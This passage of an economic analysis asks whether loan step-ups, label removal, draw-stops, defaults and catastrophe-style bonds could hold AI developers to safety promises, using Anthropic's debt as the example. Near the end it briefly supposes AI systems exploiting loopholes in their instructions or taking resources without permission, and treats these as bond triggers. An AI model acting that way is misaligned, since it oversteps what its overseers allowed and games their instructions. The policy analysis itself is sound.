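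A contract term could also turn a general promise into one that outsiders can check, which might be worth more than the penalty attached to it. After the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Nobody can test a borrower against a promise that general, so a loan contract would have to specify which models it covers, what evidence would justify confidence, who checks that evidence and by what date.

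Publicity could add a larger cost. Hindustan Times put Anthropic's market value near $1.18 trillion in late November. If news of a missed safety target lowered that value by 0.1%, shareholders would lose about $1.2 billion, more than six times the five-year penalty at 25 basis points. Avoiding half of that loss would be worth about $590 million, almost the cost of the cheaper one-month delay. The 0.1% figure is purely an assumption, and a fall that small would be undetectable in a share price that dropped 8.5% on its second day of trading.

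Shareholders might even welcome news that a developer had missed a safety target. A company usually misses an emissions target because it has done too little, but a developer could miss a safety target because it released a profitable model early. Customers and regulators might object, but investors might buy the shares because they expect higher revenue. The reputational argument is therefore weaker for AI than for emissions, unless a missed target also suggests future accidents, lost customers or new regulation.

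The breach also has to become public, and a safety term would ensure that only if the contract required publication. Loan borrowers can report their results privately, and a listed company might see no need to mention a charge of $7.5 million, which is about 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Adding a publication requirement would cost almost nothing, and it would work even if Anthropic never drew on the facility.

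### Why it might fail or backfire

A developer might instead treat a small penalty as a fee for breaking the promise, as parents did with the day-care fine. An executive who wanted to release a model could compare a known penalty of $37.5 million a year with $600 million of revenue, which would make the release look like an ordinary business decision.

This seems less likely for a developer whose leaders and staff care about safety for its own sake, but such a developer also needs the penalty least. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A penalty of 25 basis points isn't needed if Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is sincere, and it is too small to prevent him from breaking that promise if commercial pressure is strong enough. It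 would change the decision only of a company that is almost indifferent between complying and not complying.

A label could also reward a developer for what it already does. Thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, while refusing to slow down unless the whole industry does. A lender seeking a target Anthropic would agree to could choose the evaluators. The company would probably comply, collect any discount and describe its debt as safety-linked, without changing its decisions about when to release models.

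Such a term could still discourage a developer from abandoning its evaluators later, when they had become inconvenient. Thezvi also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research, so the temptation to limit evaluators may grow. Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety measures. Under a five-year clause signed now, abandoning the evaluators would cost $37.5 million a year at 25 basis points with the facility fully drawn. That would probably be enough if the evaluators cost $10 million a year and never delayed a model, but it would not be if they held up one release a year by a week.

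## Debt terms with heavier consequences than a small step-up

A penalty on Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility would have to be about 267 basis points, more than ten times the customary step-up, to make avoiding it worth giving up $1 billion. Lenders could write a step-up that large into a contract, and they could also threaten to remove a safety label, refuse further loans or demand repayment. But the developer would have to agree to any of these terms, and it can raise money elsewhere.

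### Larger step-ups and rating-linked interest

Anthropic has already signed a contract with an increase larger than 267 basis points. The interest on its notes for Broadcom's rent is 400 basis points higher if it issues them during a "Breach Period". The same increase on a fully drawn $15 billion facility would cost $600 million a year.

Lenders also raise interest when a borrower's credit rating falls. A one-notch downgrade by Moody's, from A3 to Baa1, was enough to raise the coupon on $1.25 billion of Schering-Plough's bonds from 5.30% to 5.55%, according to GlobalCapital's *Downgrade triggers step-up clause*. The increase cost the drug company about $3.1 million a year. It was no larger than an ordinary sustainability step-up, and GlobalCapital called the clause uncommon.

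The differences are much larger when weak borrowers raise new money. In September 2026, AI borrowers rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, were paying yields of roughly 9% to 10%, and lower-rated ones could face up to 14% to 15%, according to CNA's *AI borrowers face tough sell in risky corners of US credit market* (2026). These are market yields, not contractual increases, but they show that lenders will charge several hundred basis points more when they doubt a borrower can repay.

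Lenders charge for default risk because they bear it. Larry Holzenthaler, a portfolio manager at Catalyst Funds, told CNA that creditors only get their money back if all goes well and take the losses if it doesn't. If a downgrade means the yearly chance of default has risen by 2 percentage points, and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, they need another 120 basis points to break even.

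Lenders have no comparable figure for a missed safety target. Borrowers with sustainability-linked loans default less often, but Du and colleagues attribute this largely to banks choosing safer companies. Lenders therefore have little evidence that the sustainability terms themselves protect their money.

Rating-linked terms are also easier to check. Under one American prospectus on CapEdge, a site that republishes company filings, the interest changes only if the company merges, liquidates or disposes of a major subsidiary and at least one rating agency cuts the bonds below investment grade around the same time. A safety clause could copy this design by raising the interest only if a serious incident led to a downgrade. Lenders would have a financial reason to want such a clause, but it would miss any harm that left the developer able to pay its debts.

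A developer would have little reason to accept a very large safety step-up. On the earlier assumptions, it would sign only if its gain from signing were at least 1.2 times the cost of complying. For the $1 billion sacrifice, that is $1.2 billion, or 160 basis points a year on the fully drawn facility. The banks' whole margin is only 125 basis points at a BBB- rating and 75 at A, so even lending at no margin would not offer the developer enough.

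Anthropic could also avoid the penalty by repaying the credit line from its cash. It might not do that over 25 basis points, but it probably would over 267. Avoiding a step-up this way can be harder with a bond. Latham & Watkins' *Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* (2023) notes that the market generally takes a poor view of issuers that repay early for this reason.

Lenders can impose heavier terms when a borrower has few alternatives. Anthropic has many, including an option to borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to The Business Times. Other AI borrowers have had to concede more. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Investors Show Signs of Fatigue After $300 Billion Binge* describes borrowers agreeing to repay principal early, cap building costs and provide guarantees that data-centre rent will be paid. One investor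 turned down a $14 billion bond offering for an Oracle data centre partly because the borrower could repay it early.

All of those concessions protect repayment. Even if Anthropic badly needed money, private lenders would probably use their bargaining power to ask for more protections of that kind. A government that lent to a developer or guaranteed its debt would be more likely to insist on a safety term, because it also has to deal with harm to the public.

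### Losing the label

Lenders can also punish a borrower by "declassifying" its loan, which removes the sustainability-linked label and leaves an ordinary loan in place. Mondaq calls this the "ultimate sanction" for such a loan. The LMA's original 2023 template named one trigger, a failure to agree on new terms after an event such as a merger. The August 2026 revision added repeated failure to deliver the certificate that reports the borrower's results, and a breach of the sustainability terms for a "prolonged period". The lender and borrower decide how long that period is, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA* (2026).

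Missing a target is not one of the template's standard triggers. Lenders sometimes ask to add several consecutive misses as a trigger, according to Slaughter and May's *ACT Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms*, which they can do because the template is only a starting point for negotiation.

Declassification, in which lenders remove a loan's sustainability-linked label, can save the borrower money. Under the 2023 template, it ends the whole margin adjustment, including any penalty. A developer paying an extra 5 basis points on $15 billion after a missed target would therefore save $7.5 million a year. Slaughter and May report that some lenders want the highest margin to apply after declassification instead. Borrowers reply that the penalties shouldn't apply once the label is gone.

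The American model terms have no declassification clause. Their example wording allows a higher margin for a set number of days if the two sides can't agree on revised targets. After that, the adjustment ends, and neither side can call the loan sustainability-linked without the other's consent.

A borrower mainly stands to lose its reputation. If it has publicised the loan, it may have to disclose that the lenders removed the label, which Slaughter and May warn could hurt its share price. Kim and colleagues find that borrowers pay substantial fees to obtain linked loans, and these fees are a rough guide to what the label is worth to them. The label could be worth less than the fees if some of the money pays for monitoring, or more if the label also helps to win customers.

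Banks have their own reason to want a clause that lets them remove a loan's sustainability-linked label. Norton Rose Fulbright's *What do you need to know about the new LMA drafting* says the clause's most important effect is to reduce banks' risk of being accused of greenwashing. Removing the label solves that problem for the bank even if the borrower doesn't improve.

A developer would probably sign a declassification clause, because it costs nothing until the lenders use it. The clause would be more useful with a trigger that outsiders could recognise. Some model terms compared in JD Supra's *SLLs* let lenders declassify a loan after an ESG controversy, and a safety-linked loan could treat a serious AI incident the same way. Losing the label would matter most if customers or regulators had come to rely on it, but no AI developer's debt seems to have such a label yet.

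The LMA's revision also covers "sleeping" loans, which the borrower signs before agreeing on targets. This might suit loans tied to AI safety, because methods for testing models are still changing. But a developer could advertise a safety-linked loan before it had promised anything specific. If the two sides never agreed on targets, the lenders could only remove the label.

### Blocking further borrowing

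A draw-stop prevents a company from drawing more money from its credit line. A company that has borrowed nothing can still lose the right to borrow, whereas a margin ratchet costs little or nothing on an undrawn line.

Credit agreements commonly let lenders refuse new loans while the borrower is in default, but the LMA's template has no such draw-stop for sustainability failures. Pinsent Masons explains that under the 2026 revision, a sustainability failure affects the loan's margin and label. A lender that wanted to stop a developer from borrowing after a safety breach would have to negotiate a separate clause.

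The cost to the developer would depend almost entirely on when the block applied. Losing a $15 billion credit line in June 2026 would have had little effect on Anthropic, which had $112.4 billion in cash. If it later needed the full amount and had to pay 4 percentage points more elsewhere (an illustrative figure), the block would cost $600 million a year, a stronger incentive than any customary step-up. If no other lender would step in, the company could fail.

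This makes a draw-stop a poor match for most safety commitments. It puts the least pressure on a developer with enough cash to delay a model easily. The pressure is greatest when the developer is short of money and most tempted to release a model early, which is useful, but a company that loses its funding may also cut its safety staff. Developers keep credit lines for emergencies, so a developer would want a large benefit to let lenders close its line over a missed target. It might accept a narrow version that blocked new loans only until it delivered an overdue safety report.

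### Making a missed target a default

The harshest sanction in an ordinary loan is an event of default, which lets lenders demand immediate repayment. Cross-default clauses can also give other lenders that right when a company defaults on one loan. For a company with as many financial commitments as Anthropic, this could cost far more than the original loan.

Sustainability-linked debt avoids this sanction almost entirely. Latham & Watkins say that missing a bond's target is not a default and that investors' only contractual remedy is the step-up or whatever replaces it. LMA's 2026 template expressly prevents a breach of the sustainability terms from becoming a default under the loan's general clauses. The 2023 version made one exception, under which a borrower could be in default for still calling its loan sustainability-linked after declassification, even though missing every target was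 not a default.

The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2024) warns that the threat of default may discourage borrowers from agreeing to ambitious targets. Suppose missing a target would trigger a default that costs a developer $1 billion. If the developer has a 1% chance of missing an easy target and a 30% chance of missing a demanding one, choosing the demanding target raises its expected cost from $10 million to $300 million.

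With a 25-basis-point penalty on the full $15 billion for five years, the same choice would cost only about $54 million. The borrower helps set the target, so a harsher sanction, including a step-up of several hundred basis points, gives it a stronger reason to insist on an easy target. The LMA made a similar point in its 2022 note *Fear of Failure*, telling lenders and borrowers not to let the possibility of failure deter them from setting ambitious targets, because the loan terms already provide for failure.

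Lenders might not carry out the threat either, because demanding $15 billion from a company that pays its interest on time could set off other defaults and make the lenders less likely to be repaid. They would more likely waive the breach for a fee. The developer would expect this, so the real penalty would be a fee whose size nobody could know in advance.

The objection is weaker for duties that the developer fully controls. The Chancery Lane Project's model clause, which it no longer maintains, offers default as an optional consequence if the borrower fails to deliver its compliance certificate within 30 days and then misses a further deadline of 15 business days. A developer that intends to publish a safety report or admit an outside evaluator runs little risk of defaulting by accident, and the threat of default could make such a promise very costly to break. But a developer with other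 sources of money would still hesitate to put all its debts at risk in a dispute over, for example, whether it had given the evaluator enough access.

### Bonds that put investors' principal at risk

Two recent proposals would use bonds to cover harm from AI. Both adapt catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. The investors earn a high return in most years and lose their money if the disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds for large-scale disasters. The other proposal, for AI risk bonds, covers harmful "rogue" behaviour by present-day systems, such as exploiting a loophole in their instructions.

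| | Bond with a safety step-up | AI risk bond | AI catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where investors' money goes | To the developer | Into escrow | Into a separate company, as collateral |
| What happens after the trigger | The developer pays investors more interest | Investors lose some or all of their principal, which compensates victims | Investors lose some or all of the collateral, which funds payouts |
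| What raises the developer's cost | Missing the target | Investors' belief that a payout is likely | A poor score on a safety index |

With a step-up, the developer pays investors when something goes wrong, whereas investors bear the loss on the other two bonds. The payout from those bonds may help the developer by covering claims it would otherwise have to pay, which could make it less careful. Any incentive to be safer has to come from the price the developer pays for the cover beforehand.

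For AI risk bonds, that price comes from a model in which cautious investors choose between the bond and a safe asset. If the trigger occurs, they lose everything. If it doesn't, they receive R for each dollar invested. Competition sets R at the level where the bond and the safe asset are equally attractive:

(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Here q is the probability investors assign to a payout, r is the safe asset's return per dollar, and a measures how much investors dislike risk. If the safe asset earns 4% and a is 1 (both illustrative), the bond must return 7.8% when investors see a 2% chance of a payout and 11.9% when they see a 4% chance.

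A developer can lower this price by making its system safer or by disclosing more. Disclosure helps because investors who are less uncertain about a system see less chance of an extreme result, as long as they expect the average result to be better than the trigger. Investors wouldn't have to judge the technology themselves, because independent auditors would rate how well the developer manages its risks, without claiming to predict what the system will do.

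AI Frontiers proposes a more explicit link between safety and price. The developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", built from independent assessments of its safety practices. AI Frontiers assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a yearly payment that covers this loss plus four to six times as much, or 10% to 14% in total. Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

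At that size, the incentive is smaller than in an ordinary loan ratchet. One developer's share of the cover would be at most $100 million. If a poor safety score raised its rate from 10% to 14%, it would pay an extra $4 million a year, compared with $7.5 million for a 5-basis-point penalty on Anthropic's fully drawn facility. Each developer would need about $10 billion of these bonds to reach the $400 million a year that would justify a $1 billion sacrifice, but AI Frontiers hopes the whole market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

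The main objection to both proposals is that triggers are hard to define. AI Frontiers discusses three kinds:

- A court award is accurate, but victims and investors may wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows quick payment but may not correspond to real harm.
- A threshold for losses across the whole industry avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but makes each developer less accountable for its own failures.

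AI Frontiers suggests that a measurable technical failure could move the money into escrow, and a court could later confirm who was liable before anyone received it. This would secure the money early, though victims would still have to wait for the court.

Proponents of AI risk bonds reply that no regulator could list every harmful behaviour in advance, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. They would let each developer define its own trigger before selling the bond. If the definition were too narrow, lenient or vague, investors would demand a higher return or refuse to buy.

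That reply works for vague triggers, since investors dislike not knowing when they might lose their money, but not for narrow ones. A narrow trigger makes a payout less likely, so investors should accept a lower return. In the example above, a definition that cut the chance of a payout from 2% to 1% would reduce the required return from 7.8% to 5.9%, so the developer would save money by covering less. Auditors could mark down a bond with a weak trigger, but an investor who cares only about returns would still find it safer to hold.

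Neither bond gives the developer money to spend, because the investors' principal stays locked away. The developer gets insurance instead, and by AI Frontiers' figures it would pay 10% to 14% a year for cover that it expects to pay out 2%, which is five to seven times the expected loss. Anthropic could meet a $500 million claim with less than half a percent of its June cash. Investors may want an even higher return, since an AI disaster would probably also hurt their technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that they could hedge by betting against those shares, but that would also cost money.

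Proponents of AI risk bonds acknowledge that a fully funded bond doesn't spread risk across many developers as an insurer would, but they argue that it guarantees money for victims even in a disaster that might bankrupt an insurer. This guarantee helps victims but gives a developer little reason to pay for the bond.

A wealthy developer would therefore be unlikely to meet the participation condition voluntarily. A smaller one might, if a single lawsuit could ruin it or if its customers insisted on cover. AI Frontiers also suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence, as they do for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. By signing, the developer would then gain permission to operate, which is worth far more than any of these coupons. The regulator would also have to set the trigger, because otherwise a developer could comply with a cheap bond that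 almost never paid out.
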